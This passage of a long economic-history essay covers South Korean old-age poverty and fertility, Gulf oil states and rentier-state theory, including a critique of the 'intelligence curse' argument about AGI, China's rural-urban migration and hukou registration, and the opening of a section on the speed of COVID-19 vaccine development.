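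Many of the South Koreans who built the factories are now poor. In 2023 about 38 percent of South Koreans aged 65 or over had less than half the median income, compared with about 15 percent in rich countries on average. Some own valuable homes, so the income figures overstate their hardship. Slower industrialization would have given workers more years to pay into pensions, but the government also chose to delay them. Parliament passed a pension law in 1973, and the government shelved it after the oil crisis. Pensions began in 1988 and reached the urban self-employed only in 1999. Japan grew as fast but extended pensions to its whole population in 1961, at an income level that South Korea reached in the early 1980s. Old-age poverty in Japan is about 20 percent.

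South Korea also has one of the lowest birth rates in the world. At 2024 rates a woman would have 0.75 children, up from a low of 0.72 in 2023, and provisional figures for 2025 are close to 0.8. If speed were the cause, countries that grew faster should have fewer children:

| | Years for income to double | Children per woman, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 29 | 1.4 |
| France | 18 | 1.6 |
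| Italy | 14 | 1.2 |
| Germany | 14 (West Germany) | 1.4 |
| Japan | 9 | 1.15 |
| Taiwan | under 12 | 0.9 |
| South Korea | 9 | 0.75 |

The doubling times, which cover 1950–1973 in Europe and Japan and 1960–1990 in Taiwan and South Korea, loosely fit the idea that faster growth leads to lower fertility. The economist Claudia Goldin has suggested that women's work changes quickly in a fast-growing country while men's ideas about housework and childcare change slowly, so women put off marriage and children. But Japan grew as fast as South Korea and its fertility rate is about one and a half times as high, while Chile, which never grew nearly as fast for as long, has a rate of only about 1.0 child per woman. The timing also fits poorly. South Korea's rate fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, when the economy was growing by only 2 or 3 percent a year. The cost of housing and private tutoring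 is a more likely cause of that fall.

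## Sudden oil wealth in the Gulf states since the 1950s

Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the seven emirates that formed the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 1971 became rich from oil although few of their people worked in the oil industry, whereas South Korea and Taiwan became rich by moving their people into factories. Before oil, people in the Gulf states lived by herding, growing dates, trading, fishing and diving for pearls. The pearl trade collapsed around 1930, as Japanese growers sold cultured pearls and the Depression reduced demand.

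Saudi Arabia found oil in 1938 but exported little until after the Second World War. Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946, Qatar in 1949 and Abu Dhabi in 1962. Foreign companies ran the fields and set the price. The Saudi government won a half share of the profits in 1950, and Kuwait's government did the same a year later.

### Booms and a crash

In Maddison's older series, Kuwait's income per person in 1950 was about three times the American level, although Kuwait Town still brought in much of its drinking water by boat. That figure included the oil companies' share of oil income. Saudi income per person rose nearly fivefold between 1950 and 1973.

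In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab governments cut oil production. By January 1974 the price of oil had roughly quadrupled, to about $12 a barrel. Governments were also taking over the fields, so they kept most of the extra money. Saudi oil revenue rose from about $4 billion in 1973 to more than $20 billion in 1974. After the Iranian revolution caused a second price rise, it reached over $100 billion in 1981.

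High prices then led consumers to use less oil and companies to open new fields elsewhere. Saudi Arabia cut its own output by more than half to support the price, but the price collapsed anyway in 1986, and Saudi oil revenue fell below $20 billion. Income per person dropped by roughly half in the 1980s, partly because the population grew quickly.

Oil prices recovered after 2000, and Qatar became a large exporter of natural gas. By 2024 income per person at market exchange rates was about $76,000 in Qatar, $50,000 in the UAE and a little over $30,000 in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. Oil still provided about 60 percent of the Saudi government's revenue, down from around 90 percent in 2011.

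In 1960 a newborn could expect to live about 45 years in Saudi Arabia, 50 in the UAE and 60 in Kuwait and Qatar. By the early 2020s the figure was around 80 in all four. Oil does not explain all of the gain, since life expectancy also rose in Tunisia, which has little oil, from the low 40s to the mid-70s. The figures for Qatar and the UAE are also inflated because most residents are healthy migrants who go home before old age.

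| Rounded figures | Adults who could read, earliest survey | Adults who can read, latest | Foreign share of workforce, 1975 | Foreign share of workforce, early 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 71% (1992) | over 95% | 43% | about 75% |
| Kuwait | 60% (1975) | over 95% | 69% | about 80% |
| Qatar | 76% (1986) | over 90% | 81% | about 95% |
| UAE | 54% (1975) | over 95% | 85% | about 90% |

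### How the money reached citizens

Kuwait's ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, began distributing the oil money in the early 1950s by buying land from leading families. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, says the prices had little relation to market value. Qatar and the UAE copied the method a decade or two later, while the Saudi kings had been giving land away since the 1920s and 1930s. Because the government was always willing to buy, land became a safe investment for speculators.

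Most citizens received their share of the oil wealth through government jobs. They also got free schooling and health care, cheap electricity and water, and help with housing. The law helped merchants by requiring foreign companies to sell their goods through local agents. Many of the region's great family fortunes began with the right to sell one brand of car.

Easy money also fed a stock market bubble in Kuwait called the Souk al-Manakh. Buyers paid for shares with cheques dated months ahead, at a premium of 50 to 200 percent a year over the current price. For example, a buyer might write a cheque for 200 dinars, payable in a year, for shares worth 100. Unless the price doubled, he could pay only by buying more shares with another post-dated cheque and selling them at once for cash. Debts grew until July 1982, when some dealers tried to cash their cheques early and the market crashed. The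 government compensated investors it classed as small, including people owed up to 2 million dinars ($6.75 million).

Governments saved some of the money in sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned pools of investments. Kuwait set up the first in London in 1953, eight years before it became independent. From 1976, Kuwait had to put a tenth of its revenue into a Future Generations Fund. Abu Dhabi created its main fund in the same year, and Qatar followed in 2005. Kuwait's savings supported Kuwaitis in exile during the Iraqi occupation of 1990 and 1991, and then helped pay for rebuilding.

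### Citizens and migrants

Gulf governments needed far more workers than they had citizens, but they did not want to share the oil money with the newcomers, because each new citizen would have reduced everyone else's share. Rulers also used benefits to keep the loyalty of families and tribes that could threaten them, and had less need to win over foreigners, whom they could deport. Kuwait's nationality law of 1959 therefore reserved citizenship mainly for descendants of people who had settled there before 1920. Beblawi observed that restrictions on foreigners tightened as oil wealth grew, and were stricter in the 1970s than in the 1960s.

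Under the sponsorship system, or *kafala*, a migrant could live in a Gulf state only if a citizen or company sponsored him. Some citizens sponsored foreign tradesmen in name only, in return for a cut of their earnings. A labourer's sponsor was usually his employer, who could stop him from changing jobs and, in some states, from leaving the country. Many employers also kept workers' passports. Workers had often borrowed to pay a recruiter, so they could not afford to quit.

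Beblawi thought that migrants usually lived more comfortably than they had at home, though this was truer of engineers and teachers than of builders in labour camps. Migrants' wages supported millions of relatives abroad, but long residence gave the workers no security. After Yemen declined to back the coalition against Iraq in 1990, Saudi Arabia ended Yemenis' right to stay without a sponsor, and some 800,000 left. Kuwait had about 400,000 Palestinian residents before the Iraqi invasion, many of them born there, and allowed few to remain afterwards.

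Labour reform was slow. Qatar let most migrant workers change jobs without their employer's consent in 2020, a decade after it won the right to host the football World Cup, which drew foreign attention to its building sites. Saudi Arabia loosened its rules in 2021. The Gulf states handled sudden wealth well for their citizens' living standards but badly for the rights of the migrants who did most of the work.

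### The theory of the rentier state

The economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran in 1970, defined a rentier state by the large payments it receives directly from foreign people, companies or governments. Economists call such income rent when it comes from owning something scarce, such as an oil field, and not from work. Beblawi's definition has four premises:

1. Rent dominates the economy. Every economy has some rent, so this is a matter of judgement.
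2. The rent comes from abroad. Rent paid by people at home requires a productive economy to pay it, while foreign rent can support a country that produces little else.
3. Only a few people create the wealth, and the rest distribute or spend it. A country that lives on tourism does not qualify, because tourism employs many people.
4. The government receives most of the rent.

The Gulf states of the 1980s met all four conditions. According to Beblawi's figures, oil provided more than 90 percent of government revenue and 60 to 80 percent of GDP, but employed only 2 or 3 percent of the workforce.

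He drew two conclusions from these premises. The first was that such an economy creates a "rentier mentality", in which people stop connecting income with work and risk. The second was that a government that hands out money and collects almost no taxes faces weaker demands for a say in how it spends. Medieval and early modern kings, by contrast, had to bargain with the people they taxed, and parliaments grew out of that bargaining.

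### Work, schooling and the rentier mentality

The evidence on work seems at first to support Beblawi. In Kuwait and Qatar the state employs about four in five working citizens. Schools have had huge budgets but modest results. In the OECD's 2022 test of 15-year-olds, the average mathematics score was 389 in Saudi Arabia and 414 in Qatar, compared with 472 across the OECD's mostly rich member countries. The UAE averaged 431, raised by the scores of foreign pupils in private schools.

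Young citizens who studied just enough to qualify for a ministry were responding sensibly to the jobs available, and no special mentality is needed to explain their choice. A public job paid citizens more than most private firms would, for shorter hours, and it was hard to lose. Private employers preferred migrants, who cost less and could not easily leave.

Recent reforms in Saudi Arabia help test whether attitudes to work are fixed or people respond to laws and pay. In 2016 Mohammed bin Salman, soon to be crown prince, launched Vision 2030, a plan to reduce dependence on oil. The government let women drive in 2018, and in 2019 it let them travel without a male guardian's permission and banned employers from discriminating by sex. It also cut subsidies, which gave families a reason to want a second income. The share of Saudi women working or looking for work rose from about 18 percent in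 2016 to around 35 percent in 2024. Changes to the labour survey make the exact size of the rise uncertain, but a doubling in eight years is too fast to be explained by a new generation replacing an older one. It fits better with people responding to laws and pay than with a fixed attitude to work. Several of the reforms came at once, so the contribution of each is unknown.

The reforms did not extend to politics. Weeks before women could drive, the authorities arrested several of the campaigners who had demanded it.

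Rentier theory also predicts badly run state companies, since officials have little reason to care about profit. Hertog (2010), in *Defying the resource curse*, found that several Gulf monarchies had built highly profitable and well-managed ones, such as the Saudi petrochemical company SABIC, even though their public sectors were generally poor. Hertog argues that this success depended on rulers who had no history of populist mobilization and could make economic policy without much outside interference. They could therefore protect a company from demands for jobs, which Egypt's leaders, for instance, had encouraged after their revolution. The drawback is that this protection depends on a ruler whom few people can hold to account.

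### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

The Gulf's history alone cannot show whether oil hinders democracy, because its rulers were autocrats before they had oil. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, therefore compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, allowing for income, religion and other differences. He found that states that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, including outside the Middle East. This is one part of the "resource curse", the broader claim that countries rich in natural resources tend to be worse governed, grow more slowly or have more civil wars.

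Ross tested three possible explanations and found some support for each:

- The rentier effect: governments use low taxes and generous spending to reduce demands for accountability.
- The repression effect: oil pays for larger security forces.
- The modernization effect: growth from oil does not bring the social changes, such as new kinds of work, that tend to produce democracy.

The Gulf fits the spending part of the rentier effect better than the tax part. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, jobs and benefits. But the government introduced a 5 percent sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020 without creating an elected parliament. The political scientist John Waterbury had already argued that taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but not demands for democracy.

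Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged Ross's result in 2011. Countries with oil may differ from countries without it in unmeasured ways, so Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no resource curse. They counted 45 of the 53 countries that relied on resources as either helped or unaffected by them.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and raised two objections. First, Haber and Menaldo had looked only at oil countries, most of which had become somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil had done so faster. Second, most of the long series contains almost no information about oil. No country produced $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

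Andersen and Ross split the data by period. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers, or five times as often if only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person count as oil producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments taking over, in the 1970s, the profits that foreign companies had kept. The timing supports this, but oil prices rose in the same years, so the data cannot fully separate the effect of ownership from that of price.

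Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites an analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies that found a clear negative effect of oil on democracy. He also addresses the possibility that the link exists because autocracies pump more oil. He argues that companies avoid badly governed countries, so poor government should make a country look less rich in oil and make any harm from oil harder to detect.

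Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that oil's effects vary from place to place. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democracies, those in the Middle East have remained autocracies, and results in Africa and Southeast Asia are mixed. They locate the curse almost entirely in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, where they suspect survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. Many small Arabian dynasties lost their lands to stronger neighbours. Britain protected Kuwait, Qatar and the other emirates until they became independent, so their monarchies may have lasted for reasons largely unrelated to oil. When Smith and Waldner correct for this bias, the evidence of a curse disappears.

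The correction removes some of the most oil-rich states, and with them much of the evidence that could show an effect. The safer reading is that oil has helped existing autocracies last since the 1970s, to a degree that depends on who supports the ruler and what institutions he inherited. Kuwait is as dependent on oil as its neighbours, but for much of the period after 1963 it had an elected parliament that argued with ministers. The emir suspended the parliament in 2024 for up to four years.

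### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the theory to artificial intelligence in a series of essays from 2025, *The Intelligence Curse*. They are concerned with AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which here means AI able to do people's jobs more cheaply than they can. Their argument has four main steps:

1. States and companies invest in ordinary people because those people bring in taxes and profits, or because they can vote or revolt.
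2. A rentier state gets its money elsewhere, so it gains little by building schools or paying people well.
3. If AI does most of the work, governments will live on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems, and employers will not need workers.
4. Governments and companies will then stop investing in people, who will have no wages or bargaining power with which to object.

They expect this curse to be worse than oil's because oil runs out, which gives a government a reason to develop other industries, and because an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. One warning sign they suggest is governments becoming as dependent on corporate taxes as oil states are on oil. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022.

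Gulf governments did not need their citizens' taxes or labour, yet they built schools and hospitals for them. The migrants who did the productive work received far less. Political claims, rather than economic usefulness, decided who benefited. This weakens the argument that governments invest in people mainly for the revenue, but it makes the loss of political power more worrying.

Drago and Laine discuss a related explanation by Hertog and Ferdinand Eibl, who argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they fear a revolt. They compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of slightly above $8,000 per person in 1995–2014. Deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The comparison exaggerates the effect of politics, because Oman began exporting oil in 1967 and Equatorial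 Guinea became a significant producer only in the 1990s.

Drago and Laine do not think fear of revolt will protect people from AI. They argue that a government could take the benefits back, and that one with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would have less reason to fear a revolt. The Gulf's welfare states have so far survived the oil price crash of the 1980s and the Saudi subsidy cuts, which counts somewhat against the first point. No past case can test how those technologies would change a government's fear of revolt.

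Norway is their main example of escape. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, when they wrote. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who warns against treating his country as a model because it had a stable democracy, honest officials and working courts before it found oil. Norway also gets only about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, so it still depends on its people's work and taxes, a dependence that AGI would change.

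Readers raised other doubts when *The Intelligence Curse* was posted on the internet forum LessWrong. One rejected the standard story of the resource curse, arguing that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the contrast between them to show the effect of good institutions. Its authors replied by quoting scholars who blame a lack of taxation, and noted that one of them, Terry Lynn Karl, has nearly 5,000 citations. Citations show only that an explanation is popular, and Karl herself credited oil with helping to sustain Venezuela's democracy for decades. The economic side of the curse is disputed too. Frankel's *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?* (*Project Syndicate*, 2026) rejects the claim that rising oil and gas production must crowd out manufacturing, citing the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway.

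Another reader thought that economic pressures work too slowly to be the main danger, and that coups, propaganda or lobbying aided by AI would come first. The authors replied that such pressures can act suddenly in a crisis, as when the world wars reshaped states, and that leaders who see a change coming will act before it happens. They also argued that the two dangers are connected, because people who have lost their economic role are easier targets for a coup.

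Beblawi's definition of a rentier economy requires the rent to come from abroad, because domestic rent depends on productive customers. An AI company that sells to firms in its own country earns domestic rent, so the economy around it would not be a rentier economy in his sense. Drago and Laine reply in effect that the customers could be other automated firms, with few human consumers involved. Their argument therefore depends on nearly complete automation and is much weaker if AI replaces only some workers.

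Ownership also matters. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to protect autocrats only when governments took the profits from foreign companies. Private companies currently earn most of the income from AI, and a government that taxes them lightly does not depend on rent. But private ownership may not be enough of a safeguard. Smith and Waldner describe research by Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe on American states, where private firms own the oil and coal. Income from these resources was still associated with lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor. Countries without AI companies would face a different problem, closer to Kuwait's before 1951, when most of the profit from its oil went to shareholders abroad.

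## Migration to the cities in China since 1978

Chinese cities, like the Gulf states, relied on migrants whom they did not let settle, but these migrants were citizens of the same country. In 1978 about 18 percent of China's people lived in towns and cities. In its *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*, the National Bureau of Statistics puts the urban population at 953.8 million, or 67.9 percent, at the end of 2025. Many of these people have no right to full public services where they live. In its *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026), the bureau reports that 479.85 million people had spent more than six months away from the township or street where they were officially registered. About 122 million of them had moved within the same city. Officials call the other 358 million, a quarter of the country's population, the floating population.

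### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, an earlier attempt to industrialize China quickly by force. It merged collective farms into large communes and moved millions of peasants into industry. The urban share of the population rose from about 15 percent in 1957 to nearly 20 percent in 1960. The state took grain from the villages to feed the towns and pay for foreign machinery, as the Soviet government had done in the 1930s. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the famine of 1959–1961, most of them in the countryside.

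*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) argues that a shortage of food cannot explain the famine deaths. After the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,329 calories per person per day. The paper estimates that people needed 1,871 for heavy work and healthy children, and 804 to stay alive. The calculation subtracts only what the state took, so seed, animal feed and waste would reduce the remaining food, but it would still be well above what people needed to survive. So some villages must have had far less than others.

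Their explanation is the way the state set its quotas. Officials fixed each region's quota in advance from its past harvests, and tried to leave every region about as much as its workers needed. Productive regions therefore handed over a larger share. In this invented example, the harvest of two counties with equal populations falls by 15 percent, the size of the national fall per person in 1959:

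| Tons of grain | Productive county | Poor county |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 120 |
| Quota, meant to leave 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Actual harvest | 170 | 102 |
| Left for the villagers | 70 | 82 |

During the famine, counties that grew more grain ended up with less to eat. Across 19 provinces, death rates were higher where farms normally produced more grain per person, which was not true in other years. Because officials had exaggerated harvests, the researchers also estimated production from weather, soil and other data that nobody had a reason to falsify. They found the same pattern among counties by counting how many people born around the famine were still alive in 1990.

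By one rough calculation, the quota system explains 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths. Another study attributes about 16 percent to the political radicalism of provincial leaders. The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after the worst months, and ended the famine in 1961 by sending grain to the villages. It also sent recent arrivals in the towns back to the countryside. In 1978 the urban share of the population was still lower than in 1960.

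### Reform by trial

The reforms after Mao's death in 1976 began in farming. In late 1978, 18 families in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, secretly divided the collective's land. Each family would deliver its share of the state quota and keep the rest of its harvest. Provincial leaders tolerated the practice, and the central government first allowed it in poor areas and then promoted it everywhere, though the collective still owned the land. The economist Justin Yifu Lin compared provinces that switched at different times and found that crop output rose 42 percent between 1978 and 1984, with household farming accounting for nearly half of the rise. Farms now needed fewer workers, and many of those no longer needed took jobs in rural factories before they could move to a city.

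The government then freed prices without abolishing the plan. Suppose a steelworks has to deliver 100 tons to a factory at a state price of 500 yuan a ton while the market price is 900. The factory keeps its cheap steel, and the steelworks sells anything beyond the 100 tons at 900, so the market price decides whether it is worth making more. Lau, Qian and Roland show in *Reform without Losers* that this "dual track" can compensate everyone who would have lost from a sudden change to market prices, provided the state enforces the planned deliveries.

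It also rewarded people with access to planned goods. Anyone who could get steel at 500 yuan could resell it at 900, and Bramall's *Chinese Transition Paths* traces much of China's inequality of wealth to such trades. Anger at officials who profited this way, along with high inflation, contributed to the 1989 protests. The army killed hundreds of protesters in Beijing, and possibly thousands. The protection of losers did not last either, as state firms laid off nearly 30 million workers in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

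The third part of the method was the special economic zone. From 1980 foreign firms could invest on easier terms in four coastal zones, including Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong. The government opened 14 more coastal cities to foreign investment in 1984.

The leadership could drop such a trial with little disruption if it failed, because a zone was small and nothing had been promised nationwide. The economists Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu also argued that Chinese provinces were fairly self-sufficient, so a failure in one did not stop factories in another. Soviet ministries, by contrast, ran whole industries across the country. A success was easy to copy because the same party appointed officials everywhere and could promote the ones who had produced it.

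Scholars disagree about how far the party promoted officials for economic growth. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that leaders whose provinces grew faster in 1979–1995 were more likely to be promoted. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu studied the party's top ranks and found that factional ties and education mattered, but growth did not. Later work found a stronger link between growth and promotion for county leaders, who made many of the decisions about land and factories.

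The government also learned less from policy trials than it thought. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, studied trials since 1980. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Policy Experimentation in China* describes a database of 633 experiments drawn from 19,812 government documents. More than 80 percent took place in more developed localities, according to the working-paper version. Local politicians also made efforts during the trials that could not be repeated nationwide, and the central government did not fully allow for either bias. A policy could therefore look better in a trial than it proved to be elsewhere. This is less of a problem for household farming, which began in poor villages and had the support of the farmers themselves.

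### Household registration

The registration system, or *hukou*, dates from 1958. It worked in these steps:

1. The state assigned every citizen a place and a category, agricultural or non-agricultural. Children inherited their parents' status.
2. Moving the registration required the approval of local officials at the destination, who rarely gave it to peasants. Before 1978 the state also prohibited people from working elsewhere.
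3. In the 1980s it let peasants work in towns, but they needed a temporary permit that was hard to get. Police could arrest and deport people without one.
4. City schools, health insurance, subsidized housing and income support went mainly to people with local registration. Migrants paid more for treatment and for their children's schooling, and children generally had to take the university entrance examination in their home province.
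5. Workers who grew old, fell ill or lost their jobs usually went back to the village.

Villages thus paid to raise workers and support them in old age, while cities had their labour in between. In 2023 the rural pension was a little over 200 yuan a month, compared with well over 3,000 for retired urban employees. Permits became easier to get in 2003, and many provinces dropped the requirement. That year a young designer, Sun Zhigang, died after being beaten in a Guangzhou detention centre for migrants, and the public outcry led the government to abolish such detention. Counted from the first large migrations of the mid-1980s, the institutional lag was about two decades.

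### What easier migration added to growth

To find out how much the barriers had cost, Tombe and Zhu (2019), in *Trade, Migration, and Productivity*, first had to measure them. City incomes were far higher than village incomes, yet few people moved, so something must have made moving unattractive. In a simplified form, their measure is:

migration cost = (city income / village income) × (stayers / movers)^(1/1.5)

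The 1.5 is their estimate of how strongly migration responds to income. If a city pays three times as much as a village and eight people stay for each one who leaves, the migration cost is 3 × 8^(1/1.5) = 3 × 4 = 12. This means moving deters a typical villager as much as dividing the city income by 12 would.

They measured the costs of trade between provinces in a similar way, and built a model in which provinces trade with one another and with the rest of the world. They then lowered trade and migration costs by the measured amounts and left everything else unchanged. Together, these lower costs account for 36 percent of the growth in output per worker between 2000 and 2005. Their earlier draft, *Trade, Migration and Productivity* (Tombe and Zhu, 2015), attributed about a fifth of growth to cheaper trade within China, almost as much to cheaper migration and only 7 percent to cheaper foreign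 trade. This counts against the common view that exports drove China's growth.

The size of the gain from migration is much less certain than its existence. The 2015 draft estimated that lower migration costs raised output per worker by 12.1 percent in those five years. *The Effect of Migration Policy on Growth, Structural Change, and Regional Inequality*, a 2020 paper by Hao, Sun, Tombe and Zhu, put the gain for the same years at 4.3 percent because it used a different model. It also estimates that migration costs fell 45 percent between 2000 and 2015, which raised GDP by 18 percent, or by 11.6 to 14.4 percent under other assumptions. GDP per worker quadrupled over that period, so by the 18 percent estimate it would have risen about 3.4-fold if migration costs had not fallen.

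Easier migration had a much larger effect on where people worked. Farming's share of workers fell from 53 to 28 percent in those 15 years. At that pace the share halves in about 16 years, faster than in Taiwan or the Soviet Union. In the model, lower migration costs account for 16 of the 25 percentage points of that decline. These costs include everything that keeps people at home, including attachment to family. The method also has difficulty accounting for differences in ability, because the people who leave may be those who would earn more anywhere.

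*Migrants and Firms* estimates how migration affected factories by predicting how many people would leave each rural area and assigning them to the cities where earlier migrants from that area had gone. This keeps the estimate from being distorted by booming cities attracting more migrants. Where more migrants arrived, labour costs fell, and so did value added per worker, because firms hired more people without buying more machines. Even if a new worker lowers a factory's average, that worker may still produce much more there than on a farm.

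### Who paid

The 2020 census counted about 67 million children who lived apart from one or both parents because of migration, including some 42 million in the countryside. Zhang, Behrman and colleagues (2014) tested the same rural pupils repeatedly and compared each child's results over time. The absence of both parents lowered scores by about 5 percentile points, while the absence of one had a much weaker effect. But a comparison of 141,000 rural children in ten provinces, published in *Health Affairs* in 2015, found that left-behind children did as well as or better than those living with both parents on health, nutrition and schooling, though both groups did badly. The second study is larger but provides weaker evidence about cause, since parents who migrate may differ from those who stay. Money sent home probably offsets part of the harm, and rural schools and clinics serve children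 poorly whether or not their parents migrate.

The Hunan Provincial Government's *Income of China's Migrant Workers Continues to Grow in 2025* (2026) reports that migrant workers earned an average of 5,075 yuan (about $739) a month in 2025, and 5,774 if they worked away from their hometowns. Migrants earn less than other city workers, partly because they have less schooling. But Xin Meng and Junsen Zhang studied Shanghai in the mid-1990s and attributed most of the difference in hourly pay to unequal pay within the same occupations. Surveys of cities also miss much of the harm that migrant work does to health. Migrants often look healthier than city residents, but Yao Lu and Lijian Qin followed people from 2003 to 2007 and found that healthier villagers were more likely to leave and that migrants in poor health tended to return.

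Farmers lost land as well. Only the local government could turn farmland into building land, and it compensated farmers based on the value of their crops. A 2011 survey of 1,791 villages by Landesa, an American land-rights organization, found that compensation averaged about $17,850 an acre, while local governments resold the land for about $740,000 an acre. The difference overstates their profit because they first had to build roads and lay pipes. Cities spent the income on infrastructure and borrowed more through companies they owned. The International Monetary Fund estimated these companies' debt at close to half of GDP in 2022.

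Air pollution came more from burning coal in factories, power stations and boilers than from migration itself. Ebenstein and colleagues (2017) compared places on either side of the Huai River, because an old policy gave cities north of it free winter heating from coal. Just north of the river, the air had 46 percent more small particles than just south of it, and life expectancy was 3.1 years lower. An earlier version of the study estimated a gap of 5.5 years, but statisticians criticized the curve it fitted to the data, so the smaller estimate is safer. China passed an air pollution law in 1987, but fine-particle pollution fell steeply only after a national plan in 2013, dropping about 40 percent in a decade.

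### Less poverty and few slums

The share of Chinese people living below the World Bank's poverty line of $1.90 a day fell from 88 percent in 1981 to less than 1 percent in 2015, and the number of poor people fell by close to 800 million. Martin Ravallion and Shaohua Chen found that up to 2001 rural growth, especially in farming, reduced poverty far more than urban growth did, so migration was not the main reason at first.

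Dylan Sullivan, Michail Moatsos and Jason Hickel (2023) dispute the World Bank's account of poverty in China. They argue that, measured by whether people could afford basic goods, poverty was low in the 1980s, when the state supplied cheap food and housing, and peaked at 68 percent in the mid-1990s. The World Bank's poverty line does undervalue rations, but such a large rise in poverty is hard to reconcile with the fall in the share of stunted children during the 1990s.

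Chinese cities also avoided the vast shanty towns of many fast-growing countries, partly through good management and partly by keeping poor families elsewhere. Registration kept many children and old people in the villages, so fewer families needed a home in the city. Employers housed some migrants in dormitories, and others rented rooms in "urban villages", former farming settlements that the city had surrounded, where villagers put up cheap apartment blocks. Migrants also kept a claim to land at home, so when about 20 million lost their jobs in the financial crisis of 2008–2009, many could go back. The authorities also used force, evicting tens of thousands of migrants in winter after a fire killed 19 people in a Beijing suburb in 2017. Even so, about a quarter of China's urban population still lived in slums in 2014 by the United Nations' definition, which includes overcrowding.

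### The limits reached by 2026

In 2014 the government abolished the distinction between agricultural and non-agricultural registration, and smaller cities made it easier to settle. The largest cities, where many of the best jobs are, became stricter. Hao and colleagues found that the share of all workers who were rural migrants doing city work in another province fell from 8.6 to 7.0 percent between 2010 and 2015. Under a 2024 plan, cities of under three million people must remove their remaining restrictions, but the largest may keep points systems that favour graduates and people with long records of social insurance.

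A property slump has since removed much of the work that migrants came for. Sales of new homes nearly halved between 2021 and 2024, and local governments' income from land fell by more than 40 percent, leaving them less money for the schools and pensions that new residents would need. Caixin's *China's Rural Migrant Workers Age as Shift to Services Weighs on Pay* (2026) reports that migrants are moving from construction into lower-paid service jobs. Their average pay rose only 2.3 percent in 2025, while GDP per person rose 5.1 percent. In December 2025, urban unemployment was 4.7 percent among migrants and 5.3 percent among locally registered workers, according to Xinhua's *China's surveyed urban unemployment rate at 5.2 pct in 2025* (2026), but the migrant figure excludes those who lost their jobs and went home.

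The supply of young migrants is also shrinking. The number of rural people in non-farm work, including those who stay near home, grew only 0.5 percent in 2025, to 301 million. Their average age was 43.3, up from 34 in 2008. Yicai's *China's Migrant Worker Population Is Aging* reports that the share over 50 rose from 17.9 percent in 2015 to 31.6 percent in 2024. In Zhao (2025), *Report urges migrants' skill development*, a researcher at a Chinese personnel institute attributes the trend to longer schooling, which keeps young people out of such work.

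The economist Scott Rozelle thinks rural children still get too little schooling. In *Invisible China* (2020), written with Natalie Hell, he notes that only about 30 percent of China's workers had been to high school in 2010, and argues that no country has become rich and stayed rich with less than half of its workers educated to that level. Part of the problem is household registration, since a county that pays for a good high school loses its graduates to a richer city. Much of the harm also comes earlier, from anaemia, untreated poor eyesight and little stimulation in infancy. In a randomized trial in 252 schools, giving short-sighted children free glasses cost little and raised their mathematics scores slightly, by 0.11 standard deviations.

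Critics reply that the 30 percent figure reflects people who went to school decades ago. By the National Bureau of Statistics of China's 2025 figures, about 43 percent of people aged 15 and over have at least a senior secondary education, and the share is higher among workers because older people had the least schooling. The threshold is also based on a small number of countries, and countries build more high schools as they get richer, so the link does not show that schooling came first. Rozelle's surveys of infants took place largely in poor inland counties, so they are a weak guide to the whole countryside. Rozelle replies that enrolment overstates learning, because many rural teenagers go to poor vocational schools. Prashant Loyalka, Rozelle and colleagues followed more than 10,000 students and found that those in vocational high schools fell behind similar students in academic ones in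 mathematics and gained no advantage in computing.

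## The COVID-19 vaccines since 2020

Scientists designed, tested and won approval for COVID-19 vaccines in less than 11 months, while China's move to the cities has taken more than four decades. Developing a vaccine normally takes ten years or more, and the COVID-19 vaccines show how much governments can shorten that process and which parts they cannot.

Before COVID-19, the mumps vaccine was the fastest ever developed. The American microbiologist Maurice Hilleman began work on it in 1963 with a swab from his sick daughter's throat, and the United States licensed it more than four years later.

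| 2020 | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | Researchers publish the genome of the new coronavirus | 0 |
| January 13 | The American company Moderna and government scientists settle on a vaccine design | 2 |
| March 16 | A first volunteer receives it | 65 |
| July 27 | Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech start their largest trials | 198 |
| November 9 | Pfizer/BioNTech announce that their vaccine works | 303 |
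| December 2 | Britain authorizes the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| December 11 | The United States authorizes it | 335 |

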